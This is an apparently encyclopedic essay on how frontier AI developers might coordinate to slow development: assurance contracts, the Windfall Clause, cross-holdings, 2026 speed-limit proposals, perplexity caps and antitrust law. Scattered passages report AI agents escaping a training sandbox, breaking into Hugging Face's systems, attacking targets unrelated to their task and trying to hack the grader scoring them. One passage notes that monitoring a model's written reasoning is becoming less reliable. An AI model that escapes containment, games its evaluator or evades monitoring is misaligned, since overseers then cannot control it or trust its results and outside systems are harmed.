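| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |

A lab always gets 3 points less by pacing than by racing, so without a contract all four race and get 0. If all four paced, each would get 3.

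The contract could instead take effect only if all four labs sign. If the other three sign, a lab gets 3 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of the others refuses, the contract lapses and the lab gets 0 either way. Signing is each lab's best choice because it can leave the lab better off than refusing would, and never worse off.

If three signatures are enough, the three signatories get 1 each and the outsider gets 6. A lab that expects exactly two others to sign does better by joining them, since it gets 1 instead of 0. But a lab that expects all three others to sign does better by staying out, since it gets 6 instead of 3. Every lab therefore wants to be the outsider, and if two hold out, the contract fails. If the labs cannot agree on who stays out and each signs with the same probability, signing and refusing are equally attractive when that probability is one-half. The contract then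 takes effect only 31% of the time (5 in 16).

Requiring everyone to sign prevents this free riding but lets any lab block the contract, for example because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. Labs founded after the signing are also not bound by it. A practical contract might require signatures only from the labs close to the frontier and release them all if an outsider caught up.

Once the contract takes effect, a lab that secretly races while the other three pace gets 6 instead of 3. The penalty needed to deter this is more than 3 if inspectors are certain to catch the breach, and more than 6 if they have an even chance of catching it. The contract may also be unlawful because, as Lawfare points out, a joint pause has the form of an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

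A test result, rather than a number of signatures, can also be the trigger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI proposal, would have developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In its weakest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In stronger versions, the developers agree in advance to pause together, or one auditor tests all their models and every developer pauses if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

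No frontier developers are known to have signed an assurance contract to slow down. Anthropic's commitments that depend on confidence in its rivals' conduct come closest, but they have no common text, no threshold and nobody to declare the condition met. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) observes that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the signatories develop AI.

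Gan models three labs developing AI, from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. With Gan's assumed numbers, racing labs spend half their compute on capabilities, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The single rule that would maximise their joint payoff extends development to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%. But if the labs only promise to follow this rule, each gains by speeding up again.

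In this model, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way in response. A small slowdown by one of the three labs may even make the others speed up, if the prize is less than three times the value each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. In both models, one lab's slowdown can lead others to slow down. How much they slow depends on the size of the prize, which nobody knows, so a contract that binds all the labs is safer.

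### Paying signatories if the contract fails

Even when the contract takes effect only if all four labs sign, they may all fail to sign. If each lab expects another to refuse, it will expect its own signature to change nothing, and a small drawback to signing, such as legal fees or worried investors, is enough to deter it.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that must build a dike to hold back a flood. Even if the mayor promises to start only when everyone has volunteered, a resident who expects one neighbour not to volunteer has no reason to do so either.

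Tabarrok's solution is to pay the signatories if the contract fails. In the four-lab example, suppose a sponsor promises 1 to each signatory if fewer than four labs sign. A lab that signs now gets 3 instead of 0 if the others all sign, and 1 instead of 0 if they do not. Signing is better in both cases, so even a lab that expects others to refuse has a reason to sign. Tabarrok calls the contract "dominant" because, in game theory, a dominant choice is the best one whatever the others do. If every lab follows this reasoning, all four sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

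Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports that the bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments run with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. Applying them to AI developers would be harder. The sponsor would have to offer a sum that matters to some of the world's richest companies and convince them it would pay. It would also need to know what each lab gains from joint pacing. If one lab would do better in an all-out race, the bonus cannot persuade it to sign, because its signature would bring the contract into force and cancel the bonus. That lab would refuse, the other three would sign, and the sponsor would owe three bonuses.

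Tabarrok also considers the case where the organiser does not know how much each person values the project. If those values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the group is large, the organiser's most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* similarly argues that the method will seldom raise much money, because organisers can rarely identify many people who value the project above a known minimum. Frontier developers are few and easy to identify, but an organiser still would not know their private estimates of the danger. The bonus also does not stop a lab from breaking the contract later.

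### A pledge by researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, proposes applying the assurance contract to the companies' staff. Each signatory would stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open. Its provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

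The organisers would first ask researchers in a survey which version, if any, they would accept. The survey was only planned, so there are no results on how many would sign. If it found enough support, a website would collect real names, check where each person worked, and keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. The site would publish a running count for each lab under a label such as "Org. A", so that signatories could see the threshold approaching and prepare.

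Requiring N signatories at every lab protects researchers from weakening their own employer while its rivals carry on, but it also makes the threshold hard to reach. If each of the seven labs had an independent 80% chance of finding N signatories, there would be only a 21% chance that all seven would succeed. A small N would be easier to reach, but the labs could then work around the missing staff.

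The proposal names several obstacles:

- Researchers could lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay.
- Foreign staff in the United States on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were dismissed.
- Staff at Chinese labs might face government scrutiny and consequences worse than unemployment.
- The organisers would have to confirm where people worked without alerting their employers, and the author knows of no risk-free way to check a work email address.
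- The survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, and so a university or similar partner.
- Many researchers might doubt that a stoppage would achieve anything, or think their own work harmless.

One reader replied that the less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so stopping work for a year would require xAI's staff to join too. Another concern was that computing power might matter more to progress than researchers do. The author thought labs still needed their researchers, but accepted that a walkout might not be able to have a major effect for much longer.

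The author was inspired by biologists who agreed to halt work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Those biologists were giving up research they had pioneered, whereas AI researchers would be stopping their employers' main business, which is closer to a strike. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios. But the statement did not oblige anyone to stop work, so its signatures are weak evidence of how many people would risk their jobs.

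### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extraordinary profits. A company's obligation would depend on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket:

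| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of gross world product, too little for it to owe anything.

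O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to spread the benefits of AI, not to slow its development. They chose the rates so that a company would always be better off earning more. A company that would keep 90% of $5 trillion if it won still has a strong incentive to race.

A larger donation could change this. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. Let t be the share of the prize that the winner donates. Let d measure how much the firms dislike giving it away, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The firms then behave as if their enmity were

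e × (1 − t)/(1 − td).

If the winner donates everything, the same causes receive the prize whoever wins, so no firm gains by cutting its precautions to finish first.

If two firms know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 0.5, a maximum capability of 2 and d = 0.3, the risk of disaster without a clause is 23%. It falls to 21% if the winner donates a tenth of the prize, to 14% if it donates half, and to zero if it donates everything. The payment in the 2060 example would therefore make little difference to the race. Bova and colleagues find that firms in this setting would prefer donating the whole prize to having no clause when d is at most about 0.4. Each firm gives up some profit but becomes much less likely to lose everything in a disaster.

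Their version is also an assurance contract, since it takes effect only if every competitor joins. They find that firms usually still want the clause after learning who is ahead, and conclude that early pledges are credible. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway, since it gains nothing from the clause and would rather be without it. The model also assumes that the winner pays. In the model, firms may still want the agreement during the race, but once a firm has won, paying only reduces its profit.

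By then, enforcing the pledge could be very difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It might defeat legal challenges, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest safeguards, such as applying the clause to subsidiaries and giving the bodies that distribute the money a stake in the company, but concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

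A company that sees only a 1% chance of such profits decades from now gives up little by signing the clause and pledging part of them. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value, even if a successful company paid the $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. For the same reason, the pledge hardly affects how fast the company works today. The clause could start to influence the race once the profits are within reach, but by then it will be expensive, and companies that have not signed will be more reluctant to do so. Investors may also prefer those companies, since they can keep all their profits.

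No frontier developer is known to have adopted the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to cap investors' returns as a partial precedent. OpenAI replaced that arrangement with ordinary shares when it restructured in 2025, before it had made any windfall profits.

### Owning shares in rivals

Developers could also share the prize by owning part of one another. If two labs compete for a prize of 100 and neither owns any of the other, the winner gets 100 more than the loser. If each owns 30% of the other, the winner keeps 70 and the loser receives 30, so winning is worth only 40 more than losing. At 50%, each receives 50 whoever wins.

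Gan's model gives an idea of how much this could matter, although Gan does not apply it to cross-holdings. Suppose each of the three labs owned a sixth of each of the others. The winner would keep two-thirds of the prize and each loser would get a sixth, which halves the advantage of winning. Gan finds that halving the reward for speed cuts the share of compute used for capabilities from 50% to 8%, lengthens the race from 18 months to about 29, and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If the labs shared the prize equally, the risk would fall to 12%, which is above the 6% under the common rule because each lab would still ignore part of the danger it creates for the others.

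These figures probably make sharing the prize look more powerful than it is. Gan chose how strongly the prize drives developers so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed of the race, and did not measure this in real developers. The estimated effect of the contest for the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger its own research creates, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap.

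Giving rivals shares binds a company more firmly than promising them part of its future profits, because the rivals already own the shares when the race ends. To avoid sharing its gains, the winner would have to dilute or expropriate its shareholders, who can sue long before it becomes enormously powerful. But companies that own shares in their rivals gain less from competing on price and quality. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that existing cross-holdings in AI have weakened competition and that regulators should make companies unwind them.

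Those existing holdings were business deals, and no frontier developers are known to have exchanged shares to slow down. Google has owned part of Anthropic since 2023 while building competing models, but the stake is one-way. According to ProMarket, Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, which buy its chips. An investor in both companies may care less about which of them wins, but Nvidia also earns more when both buy more chips, so its investments give it little reason to want a slower race.

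### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader could offer its rivals technology instead of money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from GovAI, describes two states competing to be first to a transformative form of AI. Discoveries along the way bring benefits, but some turn out to harm both states. The leader can share part of its research if the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous line of work.

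Stafford and Trager explain why cash would often fail. If the leader pays the laggard year by year, it will stop once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. The leader therefore has a continuing reason to share, even without a court to enforce the deal.

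When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind cannot threaten the leader enough to obtain a deal. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can work even if neither state can fully observe what the other is doing. They do not model spending on safety, so the laggard promises to stay out of one kind of research rather than to take more precautions. They still expect weaker competition to reduce the pressure to cut corners.

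The paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with nuclear energy in return. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. They think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also mattered, and that critics blame the assistance for spreading weapons technology.

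That criticism is more serious for AI. Power stations and bombs share some technology but are different products. The same general-purpose AI model can help with medicine, hacking and the design of its successor, so a leader that shared its methods might bring the laggard closer to the system it had agreed not to build. Sharing would also have to be thorough to remove the motive to race. In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish every capability finding immediately, because none can get ahead. If they delay publication or keep some research private, they regain some of the incentive to race.

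No frontier developer is known to have made such an exchange. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success and to assist it instead, but that help would have gone in the opposite direction, from the laggard to the leader.

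## Agreed limits on the speed of development

Speed limits directly restrict how fast developers can move, whereas sharing the prize only makes it less painful to lose a race. Frontier developers proposed several limits in the second half of 2026, but by early December none bound more than one company.

### The proposals of 2026

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July and later more than 1,300, but it did not specify how fast development should go or how to measure its speed. On 3 September, five state legislators who had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate together and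 outsiders could verify. The legislators turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar appeal in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no laboratory had solved monitoring or alignment (getting AI systems to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write down, and its tests showed that this method was becoming less reliable. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

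Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed later in September and proposed three steps. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei considered this urgent because AI's growing ability to build its own successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face breach had shown a swarm of AI agents attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind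 and Elon Musk backed the call.

None of these appeals specified a limit, but the proposals of late November came closer. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's scores. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a pause in development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

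A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer could pass each threshold only after showing it had adequate safeguards.

### What a speed limit has to settle

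A workable limit has to settle what it restricts, how to measure it, what triggers it, who decides, and what a breach costs. Four designs have emerged, and each restricts something different:

| Design | What it restricts | Measure | Trigger | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait between generations | How often AI can improve its successors | Days | A much stronger model | Fewer but larger steps, or many small ones |
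| Test period before internal use | How soon staff can use a new model | Working days and test results | A newly trained model | Tests that miss the danger |
| Cap on research compute | How many experiments a developer can run | Arithmetic operations | Use reaches the cap | More efficient methods |
| Evolving capability limits | How capable models can become | Perplexity, with other tests | A model reaches the threshold | Gains that the measure misses |

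The proposals are much vaguer about who decides and what the penalty for a breach would be. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They left it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Amodei wants legislation, which could give these decisions to a government. Bores and colleagues would let the developers negotiate the terms and do not name a penalty.

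A fine for breaking a speed limit is hard to set because nobody knows what a few weeks' lead is worth. A mandatory delay would avoid this problem. If a developer skips a 60-day wait and has an even chance of being caught, a penalty of 60 extra days would still leave it 30 days ahead on average. The penalty has to exceed 120 days for cheating to lose time on average. Even that would fail if the lead let the developer win outright before being caught.

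### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

A 60-day wait allows at most about six steps a year in which a much stronger model helps build its successor, and a 90-day wait allows about four. On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own wait of only 14 days, which allows up to 26 steps a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that this wait could get longer over time.

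Such a wait does little to slow ordinary development. If each generation takes ten months to build, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by a fifth. The effect is much larger if AI shortens each cycle. If a new model takes 120 days to build and each model halves the time its successor needs, the build times are 120, 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days, and the fifth model is ready after about 233 days. The total never reaches 240 days, however many generations follow, although in practice the speed of experiments and the supply of chips would limit this pace. With a 60-day wait between generations, the fifth model arrives after about 473 days, and every later one takes at least 60 days more. With a 14-day wait, the fifth model arrives after about 289 days. A wait therefore limits how quickly models can follow one another and gives people time between generations to examine what they have built.

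The waiting rule does not limit how large each step is. A developer that can take only four steps a year has good reason to make each one as large as possible, and its older models can continue doing research during the wait. Because the rule covers only models that are "much stronger", a developer could also avoid the wait by advancing in small increments. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

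Developers also lose a lot by waiting in exactly the cases where the wait is useful. A guest essay on Noahpinion, an economics blog, describes a research project in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%. Two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, managed 23%. A developer that leaves such a model unused for two months gives up a lot of research progress, and a rival that secretly uses one gains as much. Companies run models for internal use on their own computers, so outsiders would have trouble detecting a breach without inspectors inside the company.

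### Testing before internal use

A fixed test period gives the delay a purpose, and existing practice suggests how long it might be. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. The paper also reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and actively tested it for about three of them.

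These periods come before public release, but a developer's own staff may already have been using the model for some time. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can lead to misuse or to harmful behaviour by the model itself, and that thieves could steal a powerful model even if its developer only stored it. The unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face's systems is an example of this danger. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the developer keeps advancing with tools that nobody else has, and the public learns later what those tools can do.

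If every new model went through 20 business days of tests before staff could use it, a developer could introduce about 13 a year. The tests would need a pass mark as well as a minimum length, because otherwise a dangerous model would be cleared for use when the time ran out. A test period is safe only if the developer can contain the model during the tests. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. OpenAI's September pause, which followed an agent's escape from a training sandbox (an isolated computing environment), covered testing as well as training.

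### Capping the compute used for AI research

A developer uses compute to train new models, to run experiments on how to train them better, and to serve customers. A research cap would restrict the first two uses without taking existing products away from the public. The common rule in Gan's model of three labs similarly limits the share of compute that each lab spends on capabilities.

Whether such a cap would work depends largely on where better methods come from. Pachocki believes that AI has advanced mainly because researchers have trained it on ever larger computers, and that advances in algorithms also tend to follow access to compute. If so, a cap would slow the search for better methods as well as the training runs. But a METR staff member who writes as Tenobrus argued that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in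 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes this as a reason to base limits on perplexity rather than on compute alone.

If a cap halves a developer's research compute, and the developer's methods become twice as efficient within a year, it can then do as much research as it could before the cap. If that pace continued, regulators would have to halve the cap every year to hold the developer's effective research effort constant. They would first have to learn how quickly its methods were improving, which developers have strong reasons to keep secret.

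Research is also difficult to define. The same chips can run products in the morning and experiments in the afternoon. An AI agent that writes code for a customer does much the same computing as one that writes code for the next model. A cap on training runs alone would miss a growing part of automated research, while a cap on all computing would restrict ordinary products too.

### Limits based on perplexity

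Perplexity measures what a model has learned, whatever compute its developer used. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate perplexity, researchers take text that the model did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

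perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

The denominator is the geometric mean of the probabilities. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their product is 0.0625 and their geometric mean is 0.25. The model's perplexity is therefore 4, meaning that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4.

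OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code kept out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits and not cross the first until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

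In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. He said he was eager to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reproduces some of Kaplan's comparisons between loss and Anthropic's index of overall capability:

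| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against training models to a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz noticed a similar pattern in OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

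Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the number to make a model look worse than it is, by changing how they train the model or format the test. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z can be extremely capable, yet its perplexity is infinite on any text containing Z, because a single token with zero probability makes the probability of the whole text zero. Subtler tricks might be hard to spot.

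Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Pachocki's September essay gives this concern some support. He described how a model that has learned to have well-aligned thoughts can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to bend them to reach its goal.

Ivanov estimated how fast progress would continue under a perplexity cap by comparing 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure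 that it does, especially because developers would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict. He also notes that halving the speed might be the right amount of slowing.

Comparing developers is a more practical problem. Each developer measures loss on its own code, so according to Kaplan, outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the loss values. A common limit would therefore require a test that all developers share. Ivanov's work suggests that this is feasible. He adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens, used text written after all the models' training data ended, and got similar results for code, web pages and other text. But he could run those models himself, and an auditor would need the same access to the companies' unreleased models.

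Pachocki proposed using loss alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's criticisms are strongest against using loss alone. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers, but they depend on tests that can stop being useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A limit on any measure also leaves unknown what models just beyond it could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

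### Objections to slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, a term for companies shaping rules to protect themselves from competition. The suspicion is reasonable, since audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionally more, and equal speed limits for everyone would preserve the leaders' advantage. But a limit that applies only to the strongest models holds back the leaders and lets others catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agreed with him on both points. A company that wanted shelter from competition would be unlikely to take either position. Still, whether a law protects incumbents will depend on its exemptions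 and on who sets its thresholds.

The fear of losing the lead to China is harder to answer. If American developers reach a given capability a year late and Chinese developers keep to their schedule, the American lead shrinks by a year. Halving American speed would use up a six-month lead in twelve months. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. He supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips. Amodei also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But the United States can spend an extra year or two on alignment and keep its lead only if China slows by about as much, through an agreement, through chip controls, or because its developers have less American work to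 copy. A shorter delay, such as one 60-day wait, does not require China to slow down.

Delay also postpones AI's benefits, including the cures expected by Amodei, whose father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. As a rough calculation, suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, and a catastrophe at the outset would cancel them all. A one-year delay would lose 2% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. However, people who die during that year would not share in the later gains, and nobody can measure the reduction in risk nearly this precisely.

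Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that defenders will need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop hostile agents. But he also says that, given the stakes, "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". One way to address both concerns would be to let defenders use existing models widely while limiting how soon new models help build their successors.

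Open-weight models weaken any deal among the leading companies, because developers outside it can continue training them. Ivanov's results suggest that such training can add a lot of capability without any improvement in pretraining. The world would then have to defend against steadily stronger open models while the best defensive systems arrived more slowly. This is a reason to choose a modest limit, or to include open-weight developers, but it does not make a limit useless, because the agreement would still cover the most capable systems, which are the most likely to cause runaway self-improvement.

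Progress might also jump when a pause ended. If developers doubled their chips and found methods twice as efficient during a one-year freeze on training, the first run afterwards could use four times the effective compute of the last one before it. Lorica, drawing on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, notes that developers might spend the wait looking for better ways to train. Unlike a single pause with a fixed end date, limits that rise in stages would reduce the jump by preventing developers from using all their accumulated progress at once, and a cap on research compute would slow that accumulation.

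Other critics think pacing is too weak. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". The principles allow that reading because their limit has no starting point and can always rise. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that by racing for the lead, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. Some critics doubt the companies' sincerity. After Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

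### What the companies did from September to December

Both sides can find some evidence in the companies' conduct. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three days before Pachocki's warning, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Hassabis had also endorsed the September call, but Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month.

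Anthropic then went further than its rivals. Besides the 14-day wait, it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and reports that no particular security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. In the assurance game, a visible first move gives rivals a reason to follow. Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed that every developer accept limits, but they did not commit OpenAI to a particular one.

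The pace of releases does not establish whether the companies were sincere or whether development has slowed. A model released in November reflects earlier training, and development can continue during a pause in releases. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's graph already included an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. The pause in training and the delay to pretraining are better evidence, since they directly affect the next generation, and Anthropic's was not a response to an accident. But both were short, and each company chose the length for itself. Six weeks could be a real sacrifice, or about as long as the company needed anyway to prepare its computers and data. An outsider would have to see the training schedule from before the announcement to tell which.

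## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided separately how long to pause, and competition law (antitrust law in the United States) gives them a reason to keep deciding separately. If they had agreed to pause for six weeks, they would have promised each other to delay better products. Customers wait just as long whether the companies want higher profits or fewer disasters, and a company that wants less competition can always claim it is trying to prevent disasters. Courts therefore look first at what competitors have agreed to do and give much less weight to why.

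### The American analysis

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". A court first asks whether the companies have agreed. A lab that slows down on its own has made no agreement, even if its rivals then do the same. But companies can agree without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator had sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy without direct proof that they had discussed it with one another. A court could similarly infer an agreement if an AI company publicly offered to slow down if its rivals did, and a rival publicly accepted.

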